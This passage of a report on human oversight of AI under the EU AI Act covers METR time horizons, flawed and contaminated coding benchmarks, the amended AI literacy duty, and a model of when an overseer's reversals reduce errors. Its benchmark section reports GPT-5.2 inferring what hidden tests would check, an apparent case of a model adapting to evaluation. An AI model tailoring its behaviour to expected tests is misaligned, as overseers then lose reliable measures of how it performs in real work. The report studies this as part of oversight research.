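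GPT-5, an OpenAI model, had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, meaning that it was estimated to succeed half the time on tasks that take an expert that long. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. An overseer who knew only the 50% figure might assume even odds on every such task. For about two thirds of them, it would be more useful to know whether the model always succeeds or always fails.

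The differences between fields are larger. In a January note on the limits of the measure, METR (2026) reported that horizons for mathematics were similar to those for software, but horizons for visual computer-use tasks were 40 to 100 times shorter. A two-hour horizon in software would then correspond to one to three minutes on the visual tasks. METR has also found that AI agents do worse on messier tasks. Its main tests are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, but real work often has neither feature.

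There are also too few long tasks to test the most capable models reliably. On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs enough tasks that are long enough for the model to fail. After METR (2026) enlarged its collection in January, only 31 of its 228 tasks were eight hours or longer. The warning means that METR's tasks cannot reliably measure how often models fail at longer tasks, and it is not evidence that they do fail.

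The published figures are uncertain as well. In March, METR (2026) considered the effect of errors in its estimates of how long people take to complete tasks. One approach suggested that correcting these errors could reduce frontier models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but METR could not rule out any reduction between zero and 60%. An overseer would probably care more about the task length at which a model succeeds 99% of the time. METR does not report this because measuring it accurately would take many more tasks, all of them very short, and broken tasks would affect the result more.

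Broken tasks are a problem in tests of programming ability. SWE-bench Verified was a leading benchmark with 500 problems from real software projects, in which a model passes if its code passes tests that it cannot see. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that one of the company's models did not consistently solve. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and the audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Many of the hidden tests rejected correct solutions because they required details that the problem never mentioned. The 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark, because the audit covered only problems that models often failed. It amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the 500.

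These flaws make models look worse than they are, but OpenAI also found that every frontier model it examined had seen at least some of the material in training, which makes them look better. Each could reproduce the original solution or exact details of the problem statement for some tasks.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, then withdrew the recommendation after auditing that one too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best pass rate on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An AI-assisted review judged 27.4% of the tasks to be broken and human engineers judged 34.1% to be, so OpenAI estimated the share at about 30%. A hospital or bank could not simply correct the scores for these flaws, because some tests rejected good solutions and others were so incomplete that partial fixes could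 pass.

OpenAI had an interest in showing that flaws in the benchmark caused some of its models' failures. But it also reported evidence that high scores were misleading, including those of its own models, and independent engineers could check the individual flaws it described.

Test results can also mislead if a model detects that it is being evaluated. In OpenAI's first audit, GPT-5.2's reasoning on one problem included the line "Hidden tests will check new behavior". The model used what it had learned from the software's release notes to infer that a particular parameter existed. The problem did not explicitly ask for that parameter, but the tests required it. This single case does not show how often models do this or whether they behave worse in ordinary use, and a programming exercise is easy to recognise as a test. But if a model adapts its answers to an expected test, its score is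 a weaker guide to how it will perform at work.

A narrow product can have a related problem when its test relies on experts for the correct answers. If the scan reader is tested against radiologists' opinions and finds a tumour that they all missed, the finding counts as an error. Biopsies are a better reference, but doctors rarely take one from a patient whose scan looks clear. As the system improves relative to the experts, a larger share of its apparent errors may be the experts' mistakes.

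### Known, untested and unknown limitations

The weakness on scarred lungs is a known limitation. The provider has measured it and can describe it in the instructions. The hospital can then pass that information on to the radiologist. If she has never heard of the weakness, either the provider or the hospital failed to tell her.

The portable scanners are different because nobody has yet tested whether the system has a limitation there, though an ordinary test would show it. The instructions must cover "known and foreseeable circumstances" that may affect accuracy. The phrase more naturally covers circumstances of either kind, especially since the next item in the list, on risks, uses "known or foreseeable". A provider might argue instead that a circumstance must be both, which would exclude anything it hasn't tested. If hospitals commonly use portable scanners, a provider can foresee that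 they may affect accuracy, so under the more natural reading it should at least disclose that it has not tested them. Article 13 does not itself require the missing test, but the provider's duties on accuracy and risk management may if the intended purpose includes such images.

Other limitations are unknown to everyone. Suppose an update to the hospital's image archive compresses scans in a new way. The scans still look normal to people, but the system now misses some small tumours. A test could have revealed this, but nobody had a reason to run one.

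Frontier models do not always fit into just one of these groups. METR knows that its tests become unreliable for tasks longer than 16 hours, so performance on those tasks is a known gap in testing. But how a model fails on them may be unknown to everyone, including its developer.

It is unclear how "relevant limitations" applies to failures that nobody has discovered, since a provider cannot enable overseers to understand them. If the phrase covers only known limitations, a provider that tested less would have fewer to explain, which would reward ignorance. Articles 13 and 15 partly prevent this by requiring the provider to declare accuracy levels and the foreseeable circumstances that could affect them.

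A better reading is that the extent of the testing is itself a relevant limitation. The radiologist can understand that the provider never tested portable scanners, or that all the test scans came from two hospitals, without knowing what further tests would find. This knowledge gives her reason to be careful in those cases. It doesn't help with the archive update, because she has no reason to think anything is different.

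Article 14(4)(a) mentions "unexpected performance", so lawmakers evidently did not assume that the instructions for use would describe every failure. On this reading, a limitation that nobody could have foreseen does not by itself put the provider in breach of point (a). The provider must still give overseers a baseline for normal performance and some way to notice when the system departs from it.

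How much this achieves depends on whether the overseer can see signs of a failure. The radiologist would quickly notice if the system flagged twice as many scans as usual. But suppose the archive update makes the system miss five more of the 200 tumours in 10,000 scans. Misses nearly double, from 6 to 11, but flags fall only from 400 to 395. Chance alone typically moves the number of flags by about 20 (one standard deviation), so the weekly check would almost certainly not reveal the problem. The hospital might discover it months later by comparing the system's readings with patients' diagnoses.

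Monitoring is even harder when a frontier model does long and varied work. An expert would need two working days to redo a 16-hour task, and METR's current tests could not give the overseer a reliable figure for how often the model normally succeeds at tasks of that length or longer.

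## What the AI literacy duty requires since July 2026

Instructions for use do not help a radiologist who never reads them or cannot understand them. Article 4 is currently the only provision of the Act that obliges the hospital to do anything about what she knows, because the rule that the hospital must choose competent overseers does not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus rewrote Article 4 in July 2026 and removed its reference to a level of literacy.

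### The old wording and the new

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, contains both versions of Article 4. They compare as follows:

| | Wording of 2024 | Wording since 27 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What providers and deployers must do | "take measures to ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" | "take measures to support the development of AI literacy" |
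| Whose literacy | Staff and others who operate or use AI systems on their behalf | The same |
| What they must take into account | These people's technical knowledge, experience, education and training, the context of use, and the people on whom the systems are used | The same |
| Level for each individual | Not mentioned | No duty to guarantee any specific level |
| Help from public bodies | Not mentioned | The Commission and member states must support providers and deployers |

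The old wording already imposed a duty of effort. Providers and deployers had to take suitable measures aimed at a sufficient level of literacy, but they did not have to guarantee that level. The words "to their best extent" limited the duty to what an organisation could manage, and what counted as "sufficient" depended on the person's background and on how the organisation used the system. If the hospital had trained its radiologists seriously in 2025 and one had still misunderstood the scan reader, the hospital would probably have complied.

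The duty therefore changed less than some commentary suggests. It already required effort rather than results, and the change removed the level of knowledge that the effort had to aim for. *EU AI Act Article 4* (Clemens, 2026), a guide for freelancers, repeats the overstated view that a duty of results became a duty of means. In 2025, the hospital needed some reason to think that its radiologists knew enough. Now it needs a reason to think that its measures help them learn and suit the staff, the system and the patients.

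The Omnibus also removed the words "to their best extent". That phrase excused a small clinic that could do little, but implied that a large hospital with its own training department should do a lot. The new text does not state how hard an organisation must try.

The new sentence about individuals changes less than it seems to. It mostly rules out a "guarantee", which is stronger than the old text's "ensure, to their best extent" and which that text had not clearly required. It also leaves room to argue that the measures must be able to bring the staff as a group to some useful level, since otherwise they would hardly support the development of literacy. Doing nothing is still a breach, and giving the radiologists only a general webinar on chatbots probably is too, because that ignores the context in which they use AI.

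Two new paragraphs require the Commission to publish practical examples of how to comply, and the European Artificial Intelligence Board, where the member states are represented, to adopt recommendations that include common objectives. The recommendations are meant to help the Commission and the member states promote literacy, so they will not set a binding level of literacy for the hospital either.

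### How the duty survived

The Commission had wanted to go further, and on 19 November 2025 it proposed that the Commission and the member states "shall encourage" providers and deployers to take literacy measures. A company that ignored this encouragement would not have broken any rule. William Fry's *EU Digital Omnibus Proposal Key AI Proposals* (2025) sets the proposed wording beside the 2024 text.

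The explanatory memorandum to the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) described the existing literacy obligation as "unspecified" and added that "training obligations for high-risk deployers remain". Cuatrecasas' *Proposal to amend the AI Act (Digital Omnibus on AI)* interpreted the change as partly an attempt to avoid overlap with those obligations. On this view, the Act could do without a general literacy duty because Article 26 would cover the uses that matter most.

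Saving businesses money was another reason for the change. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing by the European Parliament's research service (Niestadt, 2026), reports the Commission's estimate that businesses would save €222.75 million from the change to the literacy duty. That was more than half of the maximum of €429.5 million a year that the Commission hoped to save through its amendments to the Act. The estimate was for dropping the duty on companies, so the adopted text will probably save less. The Commission did not carry out a separate impact assessment because it considered its amendments technical.

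Telecommunications companies supported the change, according to Niestadt. The EU's data protection authorities opposed it in a joint opinion, and the consumer organisation BEUC also objected. The Standing Committee of European Doctors objected too, because it wanted providers and deployers to remain obliged to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy. Its members include people who will have to oversee systems such as the scan reader.

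*AI training requirements should be reformed to be more practical*, from the German political foundation Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, criticises the old duty on different grounds. It argues that Article 4 led to abstract, one-off courses that were easy for officials to check but had little practical value. The foundation called for training programmes tailored to each sector. The adopted text does not clearly fix the problem. It allows tailored programmes, as the old text did, but a company can also run the same one-off course as before and has less reason to find out whether anyone learned from it.

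The European Parliament refused to drop the duty. Its *Texte adopté du Parlement, vote partiel en 1ère lecture/lecture unique* (2026) records that it adopted its amendments on 26 March 2026 by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions. The amendments kept a binding duty, but as a duty to take measures that help to improve staff literacy. The compromise of May 2026 followed the same approach. Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* reports that it required measures to support literacy and stated that nobody had to guarantee a specific level for each individual.

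Parliament approved the whole Omnibus on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification de la mise en œuvre de règles harmonisées sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2026). Both votes covered many other amendments, so they do not show how much support the literacy wording had on its own.

The European Union gives two reasons for softening the duty in Recital 8 of the amending regulation. The first is that stringent obligations to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy would not suit every type of provider and deployer, and they burden smaller companies in particular. The second is that literacy should be a strategic priority "regardless of regulatory obligations and potential sanctions". The first reason supports a softer duty, since a freelancer who translates texts with a chatbot has little in common with a hospital that reads scans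 with AI, though the old wording already let each of them decide what was sufficient for its own use. The second fits the Commission's original proposal better than the final law, because Article 4 is still an obligation that authorities can enforce.

### What counts as compliance

The Commission explains Article 4 in a Q&A that it updated on 27 July 2026, when the new wording took effect. The Q&A is not binding, but national authorities are likely to consult it. According to Clemens, who quotes from the updated version, organisations should at least provide a general understanding of AI and consider whether they are a provider or a deployer and what risks their systems pose. No training course is mandatory, there is "no need for a certificate", and an internal record of training or other measures is enough. Staff who use ChatGPT to write advertisements should know about hallucination, where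 a model presents invented information as fact.

The 2025 version, which Sidley's *AI Literacy* reproduces, is more detailed, but the Commission wrote it for the old, stricter wording. The Commission said then that organisations need not measure what their employees know about AI. Presumably the softer wording doesn't require this either, nor anything else the Commission said was not required. The demands in the 2025 version may not all still apply.

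Two of those demands would matter to the radiologist. The Commission said that asking staff to read the instructions for use might in many cases be "ineffective and insufficient". It also said that a "human-in-the-loop", a person who checks or approves an AI system's output, needs appropriate skills for the particular system. Both demands fit the new wording, because Article 4 still refers to the context of use and an ineffective measure does not support anyone's literacy. But an authority can no longer call a measure insufficient merely because it did not bring staff to a sufficient level of literacy.

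Germany's regulator has adapted its advice to the new text. In Bundesnetzagentur's *AI literacy*, the agency recommends three steps:

- **Identify needs.** The organisation finds out who develops, operates or uses which AI systems, for what purpose and with what risks.
- **Design measures.** It takes into account its role as provider or deployer, the training and experience of its staff, and the people whom the system affects.
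- **Keep records, evaluate and update.** It notes what the measures covered, how long they took and who took part, checks whether they met their objectives, and offers refresher training when systems or uses change.

The agency suggests starting with the basics of data and AI, then covering the technical aspects and risks of the systems in use, and finally training people for particular roles. None of this content is binding. Organisations do not need formal courses, external certificates or an AI officer, and the agency does not require regular checks of their measures in advance. Their choices should be plausible and understandable to others.

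For the hospital, a file that follows this advice could be short. It might list the scan reader and the chatbot, note that the hospital is a deployer of both, and explain why radiologists get an extra session on the scan reader's weaknesses. It would also give the session dates and the names of those who attended. The hospital would not have to test anyone. The agency recommends evaluating the measures, but the hospital could do that with a questionnaire asking staff whether they found the session useful.

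The Bundesnetzagentur adds that a lack of AI literacy can count as a breach of a duty of care, especially if it leads to harm. What an individual knew may therefore still matter after an accident. If the scan reader misses a tumour in a patient with scarred lungs, a court could ask whether the hospital had made sure that its radiologist knew about that weakness. Such a claim would rest on national law because, according to the Commission's 2025 answers, the AI Act does not create a right to compensation.

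### A proposed level for overseers

Neither the Commission nor the Bundesnetzagentur states what overseers in particular should know. The think tank Interface tries to do so in *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace*, a proposal published on 25 August 2026 that has no legal force. The proposal sorts people into three tiers by how they interact with AI and how serious the consequences are, regardless of seniority or technical background. People in a higher tier also need what the lower tiers require.

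| Tier | Example in the hospital | What the person should know | Evidence to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0: everyone working for the organisation | A porter who does not use AI at work | What AI is, which systems the organisation uses, their general risks and whom to tell about problems | A record of awareness training or similar measures |
| L1: people whose job requires using AI | A secretary who drafts letters with a chatbot | The system's capabilities, limits and failure modes, and how to interpret and verify its output | Training records for the system, and written reasons for the choice of training |
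| L2: people who operate or oversee high-risk systems | The radiologist who oversees the scan reader | How to monitor the system, recognise malfunction, drift and bias, and decide when and how to intervene | A documented assessment of competence, reviewed every year or when the system changes |

L2 consists almost entirely of knowledge about the system. It does not mention being able to read a scan, let alone reading one as well as the system does. This fits Article 14(4)(a), but overseers also need some skill at the task to know when to override a particular reading. The framework leaves that skill to other rules or to the hospital's judgement.

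L2 also goes well beyond Article 4, because it calls for assessing the individual. Interface presents L2 as a way to connect Article 4 with the oversight rules in Articles 14 and 26. A hospital that adopted L2 would be doing more than the law currently requires and preparing for Article 26(2).

How the hospital should conduct the assessment is less clear. Interface cites a 2024 review by Lintner, which found that the validated tests of AI literacy were made for students and the general public, that few had undergone more than basic validity checks, and that none had been tested across cultures. Interface therefore advises against certificates until validated tests are available. The same problem affects the competence assessment in L2. Until better tests exist, the hospital would have to write its own, perhaps one in which the radiologist identifies which documented weaknesses apply to a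 set of sample scans. That could show whether she knows the instructions, but nobody would have established that a good score predicts good oversight.

### Literacy and the "necessary competence" of overseers

Article 4 requires the hospital to support learning and no longer mentions a level of AI literacy, while Article 26(2) requires it to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence. The hospital could comply with Article 4 by running a good course that one radiologist failed to understand. If it then assigned her to oversee the scan reader, it could breach Article 26(2), because she must have that competence herself.

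The Omnibus left Article 26 unchanged, and its amendment to Article 4 does not appear to soften Article 26(2). Article 4 now says that nobody has to guarantee any individual's literacy, and one might argue that this carries over to Article 26(2) because overseers are staff. But that sentence begins with "This obligation", which refers to the duty in Article 4. It would also be odd to read the amendment as weakening the rule that was supposed to make a softer literacy duty acceptable.

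Recital 91 connects the AI literacy duty to the oversight duty by counting an adequate level of AI literacy as part of an overseer's competence. The Omnibus did not rewrite the recital, but whether the recital keeps a minimum level of literacy in place depends on where that minimum comes from.

A deployer could object that a recital cannot create a duty, and that lawmakers have since decided against requiring a level of literacy. It could add that Recital 91 was written when Article 4 still mentioned a sufficient level, so the word "adequate" no longer refers to anything.

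The minimum still applies, because Article 26(2) is itself binding and requires competence independently of the recital. "Adequate" can still refer to what the overseer's tasks require, even without the old Article 4. The Act's unchanged definition of AI literacy also takes into account the "respective rights and obligations" of providers, deployers and affected people. A hospital that deploys a high-risk system must have it properly overseen, so the literacy it needs from the radiologist reasonably includes understanding how that system fails.

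Overseers of high-risk systems must therefore still meet a minimum standard, but it comes from Article 26(2). Recital 91 makes it harder for a deployer to claim that professional skill alone is enough. An excellent radiologist who knows nothing about the AI system that reads the scans would not have an adequate level of AI literacy. Neither Article 26(2) nor the recital sets a measurable level. In its 2025 answers, the Commission said that its guidelines on high-risk systems would touch on literacy when discussing human oversight, so they may eventually make the standard more precise.

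This minimum does not apply in three situations. First, until the delayed high-risk rules take effect, hospitals and banks have only Article 4 to follow. The Omnibus softened the literacy duty immediately but postponed the competence duty that was supposed to remain. Second, some systems will stay outside Article 26(2) because they were on the market early enough and their design has not changed significantly. Third, the minimum never applies to uses that are not high-risk, so a company whose employees review ordinary business software written by AI no longer has to aim for a sufficient level of AI literacy in those employees.

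### When the overseer is less accurate than the system

Whether an AI system outperforms its overseer makes almost no difference to compliance with Article 4. The hospital must consider the radiologist's technical knowledge, experience, education and training, but only to choose suitable measures. It does not have to compare her accuracy with the AI scan reader's. An update that makes the system more accurate than she is does not by itself put the hospital in breach, though the hospital may have to revise its training so that she knows about the change.

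The Commission also said in 2025 that people with a degree or experience in AI development normally count as AI literate without further measures, though this depends on the tool and their qualification. An engineer who has never learned to read a scan could therefore be AI literate. She might understand the scan-reading system's error rates better than any doctor in the hospital, but she would be a poor choice to oversee individual readings because she could not judge a suspicious area that the system marked on an image.

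Compliance with Article 4 is also weak evidence that oversight works. Suppose two hospitals buy the same scan reader, send their radiologists to the same two-hour course and keep the same attendance lists. Their literacy files would be identical even if only one hospital's radiologists remembered that the system misses more tumours in scarred lungs, had time to recheck those scans and could overrule the system without a superior's signature.

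Even a perfect score in a test after the course would show only that the radiologist knew the system's documented weaknesses that day. It would not show that she could recognise an error unrelated to those weaknesses, that she would still remember them a year later, or that she would act on them when the system's output seemed confident. Experiments are needed to find out whether such courses improve oversight at all, because the hospital's records cannot show this.

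An authority can learn more from a missing training file than from a complete one. If the hospital has taken no measures, it is probably in breach of Article 4, and its radiologists may not know that the provider did not test the scan reader on portable scanners. An authority could therefore reasonably start by asking for the training records. To find out whether the radiologist can oversee the system, it would also have to ask what she knows about the scan reader, which scans she checks again and what happens when she disagrees with it.

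## When a less accurate overseer still reduces errors

Suppose the radiologist knows the scan reader's documented weaknesses, has time to recheck scans and can overrule the system without a superior's signature. Her oversight still reduces errors only if she corrects more readings than she spoils. In a paper on automated decisions, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) likewise calls oversight effective if it has a "tangible, positive impact on outcomes". Sterz and colleagues note some irony in expecting this of experts, because developers often build such systems to overcome the imperfections of the same experts who then oversee them. The radiologist can still reduce errors if she is selective about which readings she reverses.

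### Three senses of outperformance

A system may be better than its overseer only on average. The scan reader could make fewer errors than the radiologist over a year's scans but more errors on images from older scanners. If they disagree about one of those images, the radiologist is probably right.

The system could also be better in nearly every case, with no kind of scan on which she beats it. Even then, she may be able to check an answer she could not have found herself. If she overlooks a small growth behind a rib and the system marks it, she can look at the spot and recognise the growth. A reading of "no tumour" is harder to check, because she would have to search the whole scan again.

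Finally, the system could be so much better that she cannot verify an answer even when she sees it. Suppose a later version predicts, from a scan that looks clear to every radiologist, that the patient will develop lung cancer within five years. Nothing on the image lets her confirm or reject this. The same difficulty can arise with systems that are no better than people. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp (2022) argue in *Spotting When Algorithms Are Wrong* that users often have no independent way to check an output. *The AI Act in a law enforcement context* cites a similar criticism of Article 14, that people can often second-guess only obvious failures. The paper discusses software that transcribes police interviews, which is a fairly easy case because an investigator can listen to the recording.

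All three senses need an agreed reference for the right answer. Biopsies and follow-up provide one for scans, but in hiring and lending there may be none. A bank finds out whether the borrowers it accepted repaid their loans, but not whether those it refused would have. An employer never sees how rejected applicants would have performed, and its managers may disagree about what makes a good employee.

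Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, count unfair outputs as errors alongside inaccurate ones, and point out that anyone looking for unfairness must first choose a standard of fairness. The common standards cannot all be met at once. A bank might therefore say its system outperforms the loan officers because it predicts defaults better, while a critic says it does worse because it treats similar applicants differently. The bank can still compare the system with its staff on uncontroversial errors, such as a misread salary.

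### Counting corrections and new errors

A simple model, devised for this report with invented figures, shows when oversight reduces errors. The system chooses between two answers, such as "tumour" and "no tumour", and is wrong in a share *e* of cases. The overseer reverses a share *s* of the system's wrong outputs and a share *f* of its right ones. Because there are only two answers, every reversal either corrects an error or introduces one.

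After oversight, the remaining errors are the wrong outputs that she left alone and the right ones that she reversed:

error rate after oversight = *e*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

This is lower than *e* if she corrects more outputs than she spoils, so if *es* is greater than (1 − *e*)*f*. Rearranging gives a threshold for the system's error rate:

oversight helps only if *e* > *f* / (*s* + *f*)

Suppose the radiologist reverses 60% of wrong readings and 5% of right ones. The threshold is 0.05 / 0.65, or about 7.7%. If the system is wrong in 20% of cases, then out of 1,000 scans she corrects 120 of the 200 wrong readings and reverses 40 of the 800 right ones. That leaves 80 uncorrected errors and 40 new ones, so the error rate falls from 20% to 12%.

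If the system is instead wrong in only 2% of cases, she corrects 12 of the 20 wrong readings but spoils 49 of the 980 right ones, and the error rate rises to 5.7%. She corrects and spoils readings at the same rates as before, but there are fewer wrong readings to correct and more right ones to spoil. The scan reader is close to this case, having misread 212 of the provider's 10,000 test scans, or 2.1%.

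The threshold does not directly depend on how accurately she reads scans alone. If she reversed every reading she disagreed with, the final readings would all match her own, which would add errors when the system is more accurate. But she can reverse only some of them. Take the system that errs in 20% of cases, and suppose that alone she would misread 30% of the scans it gets wrong and 20% of those it gets right. Her own error rate would be 22%. She would disagree with 70% of the system's wrong readings and 20% of its right ones. If she reversed a reading only when she felt sure, she might reverse 60% of all the wrong readings and 5% of all the right ones. The final error rate would then be 12%, lower than hers or the system's alone.

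To do this, she needs some sense of when her own judgement is reliable. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) calls it "synergy" when a person and an AI system do better together than either does alone. The paper treats synergy as the most demanding form of effective oversight, more demanding than detecting a system's errors or taking over when it fails. It also warns that oversight can introduce errors and biases, as happened in the 2% case.

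### Intervening only in a known weak area

A system with an average error rate of 2% can do much worse on part of its work. Suppose 5% of scans come from an older scanner and the system misreads 30% of these. Out of 10,000 scans, the 500 from the older scanner account for 150 of the 200 errors. The other 9,500 account for 50, an error rate of about 0.5%.

The hospital may know about the older scanner from the instructions for use or its own checks. If so, it can tell the radiologist to reverse the system's readings only on images from that scanner. With the same *s* and *f* as before, she corrects 90 of the 150 errors and reverses about 18 correct readings, so the error rate falls to about 1.3%.

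| Per 10,000 scans | Wrong before | Corrected | Spoiled | Wrong after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System errs in 20% of cases; she may reverse any reading | 2,000 | 1,200 | 400 | 1,200 (12%) |
| System errs in 2% of cases; she may reverse any reading | 200 | 120 | 490 | 570 (5.7%) |
| System errs in 2% of cases; she reverses only in the weak area | 200 | 90 | 18 | 128 (1.3%) |

The last two rows differ only in the overseer's knowledge of the system. The system still outperforms her overall, but she now uses her skill only where its error rate is well above the 7.7% threshold. A less accurate overseer can therefore be useful if she knows where the system is weak.

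The radiologist also needs some skill at the task. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp distinguish two kinds of information that can give a user reason to doubt an output. Undercutting defeat is information showing that the system is unreliable in a specific case, and rebutting defeat is independent evidence that the output is wrong. The older scanner gives her an undercutting reason to doubt the outputs for all 500 images. To decide which outputs to reverse, she needs rebutting evidence, which here comes from her own reading of the images.

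If she cannot verify the system's answers at all, she would be as likely to reverse a right answer as a wrong one, so *s* would equal *f* and the threshold would be 50%. Reversing readings would then help only where the system was wrong more often than right. She could still use what she knows about the older scanner to help the patient, by ordering another test or taking a new image on a better machine.

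### When the assumptions fail

The model counts all errors equally, but a missed tumour is usually worse than a false alarm. In the provider's test of the scan reader, 206 of the 400 flags were wrong. If the radiologist checked only the flagged scans, with the same *s* and *f*, she would remove about 124 false alarms but also dismiss about 10 real tumours. Total errors would fall from 212 to 98, but missed tumours would rise from 6 to about 16. That would be an improvement only if a missed tumour did less than about 13 times the harm of a false alarm.

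An intervention that adds errors can also be justified when one kind of error does more harm than the other. If missing a tumour does *k* times the harm of a false alarm, the threshold for scans that the system reads as clear is *f* / (*ks* + *f*). For *k* = 10, this is about 0.8% instead of 7.7%. The system's miss rate was still below that threshold, at six tumours in 9,600 clear readings, or 0.06%. If the radiologist rechecked all of these scans, she would raise about 133 false alarms for every tumour she found.

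The model also keeps *s* and *f* fixed, although both may change from one kind of scan to another. Images that are hard for the system could be hard for her too. Suppose that on the older scanner she reverses only 30% of the wrong readings and 20% of the right ones. The threshold rises to 40%, above the system's 30% error rate there, so her interventions raise that rate to 35%. The hospital therefore needs to know both that the system is weak in an area and that she is good enough in that area to reduce its errors.

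Both shares may also change over time. If an update removes the errors that were easiest to notice, *s* falls for those that remain. If she comes to trust the system more and reverses fewer readings of any kind, *s* and *f* both fall.

Finally, many tasks have more than two possible answers. If a system chooses among a dozen diagnoses, a doctor who correctly rejects its choice could still pick another wrong one. If the diagnosis she picks instead is right only half the time, the threshold in the original example rises from 7.7% to 14.3%. At a system error rate of 20%, oversight would reduce errors to 18% instead of 12%.

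### The signal detection account

Signal detection theory is a standard way in psychology to separate an observer's skill from her readiness to act. Langer and colleagues apply it to the oversight of AI. The signal is an error by the system, and the overseer's evidence for it is never perfectly clear. Her sensitivity is how well she can tell wrong outputs from right ones. Her response bias is her tendency to report an error given a certain amount of evidence. This tendency depends on her criterion, which WISE's university tutorial *Signal Detection* defines as the minimum certainty she needs to decide that a signal is present.

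The theory explains why *s* and *f* usually move together. If the radiologist lowers her criterion, she reverses more wrong readings but also more right ones. To raise *s* without raising *f*, she needs greater sensitivity. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, give the usual formula for it, which in the symbols used here is

*d′* = *z*(*s*) − *z*(*f*)

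The function *z* converts each share into a position on a standard bell curve, with 50% at zero. A *d′* of zero means her reversals are no better than chance. With *s* = 60% and *f* = 5%, her *d′* is about 1.9. In Gan and Gan's simulated example of the trade-off, people who wrongly reject 5% of sound work catch 50% of the errors, and the same people catch 79% when they wrongly reject 20%.

The radiologist could instead become more cautious about overruling the system. Suppose the system errs in 2% of cases and she reverses only one in a thousand of its correct readings. If her *d′* stays at 1.9, she catches about 12% of the wrong readings, and the error rate falls from 2% to about 1.9%. Caution alone prevents the harm she did in the earlier 2% case, but it reduces errors very little, and the calculation relies on the bell curves being accurate far out in their tails. By contrast, intervening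 only on the older scanner brought errors down to 1.3%. In the theory's terms, knowing the system lets her use a low criterion where errors are common and a very high one everywhere else.

People may not adjust that far on their own. *Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (2022) describes earlier research suggesting that people shift their criterion toward an automated aid's advice, but by less than is optimal. A hospital might do better to give its radiologist a firm rule about when to intervene than to tell her that the system is usually right.

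An overseer's sensitivity depends on features of the task and the system as well as the person, according to Langer and colleagues. Gaube and colleagues say that successful monitoring requires the relevant cues to be available and the overseer to notice them and interpret them correctly. For example, if the scan reader's display does not show which scanner produced an image, the hospital could raise her sensitivity by adding that label, without teaching her anything about tumours.

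### Measuring overseers with seeded errors

A hospital that rarely learns which readings were right cannot estimate *s* and *f* from ordinary work, but it can estimate them by planting errors. It would collect past scans with confirmed results, attach wrong readings to some and right readings to the others, and ask the radiologist to oversee them as she normally would. The share of wrong readings she reverses is *s*, and the share of right readings she reverses is *f*. Because the scans are from past cases, the planted errors cannot harm a patient. The "forced error mode" that AESIA proposes could be used for this test.

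Gan and Gan recommend testing people on cases they have not seen before and whose correct answers someone else has independently established. They also insist on scoring false alarms as well as misses, because otherwise a person who rejected everything would get a perfect score. In *Beyond detection rate*, Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) similarly point out that in tests of vigilance, the ability to stay alert during long monitoring tasks, a falling detection rate can mean that people have become less sensitive or more reluctant to respond. Common tests produce too few false alarms to show which.

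The test therefore needs many scans with correct readings. According to Gan and Gan, 100 cases with errors and 100 without give a standard error of about 0.25 for *d′* in their example, and using 400 cases without errors reduces it to 0.16. If the radiologist reverses 5 of 100 correct readings, the 95% confidence interval for *f* runs from about 2% to 11%. With *s* at 60%, the threshold could be anywhere from about 3.5% to 16%. If she reverses 50 of 1,000, the threshold is between about 6% and 10%.

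If half the readings in the test are planted errors, she will probably notice and become more willing to reverse readings, so both *s* and *f* will be higher than in her daily work. A realistic share of 2% would avoid this, but the hospital would need 5,000 scans to include 100 errors. It could spread the test over several months.

Planted errors also have to resemble real ones. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes a test of AI reviewers in which researchers planted 100 errors in scientific papers, ten in each. The first errors were so basic that the AI models did as well as the test allowed. To make better ones, the researchers also had to delete text, such as the sentence explaining how a study calculated its main measure. Similarly, a hospital that planted only glaring errors would overestimate *s*.

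Errors invented by people may still differ from those an AI system makes. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that AI agents that do research may make mistakes unlike human ones, and that training on human feedback favours work that looks correct to human judges. The system's own past errors are more realistic, but the hospital has only those that somebody discovered, and these may be easier to spot than the rest.

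Tests should record what overseers do as well as what they notice. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. They disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct outputs. With these figures as *s* and *f*, the threshold would be 18.5%. But the experts changed their own ratings in 21% of instances after a planted error and 17% after a correct output. A test that recorded only whether they agreed with the AI would have overstated their effectiveness.

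Gan and Gan also propose a check for over-reliance. The hospital would measure how well the radiologist tells tumours from healthy tissue alone, how well the system does alone, and how well she does with its help. If their evidence is independent and she uses all of it, the square of the joint *d′* should equal the sum of the squares of the two separate values. With a *d′* of 2 for her and 3 for the system, the joint value should be about 3.6. A lower result would suggest that the two rely on the same evidence or that she does not make full use of the system's, perhaps because she defers to it. The comparison works only if the system reports a graded score, since a plain yes or no discards some of its evidence.

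### Checklists and empirical tests

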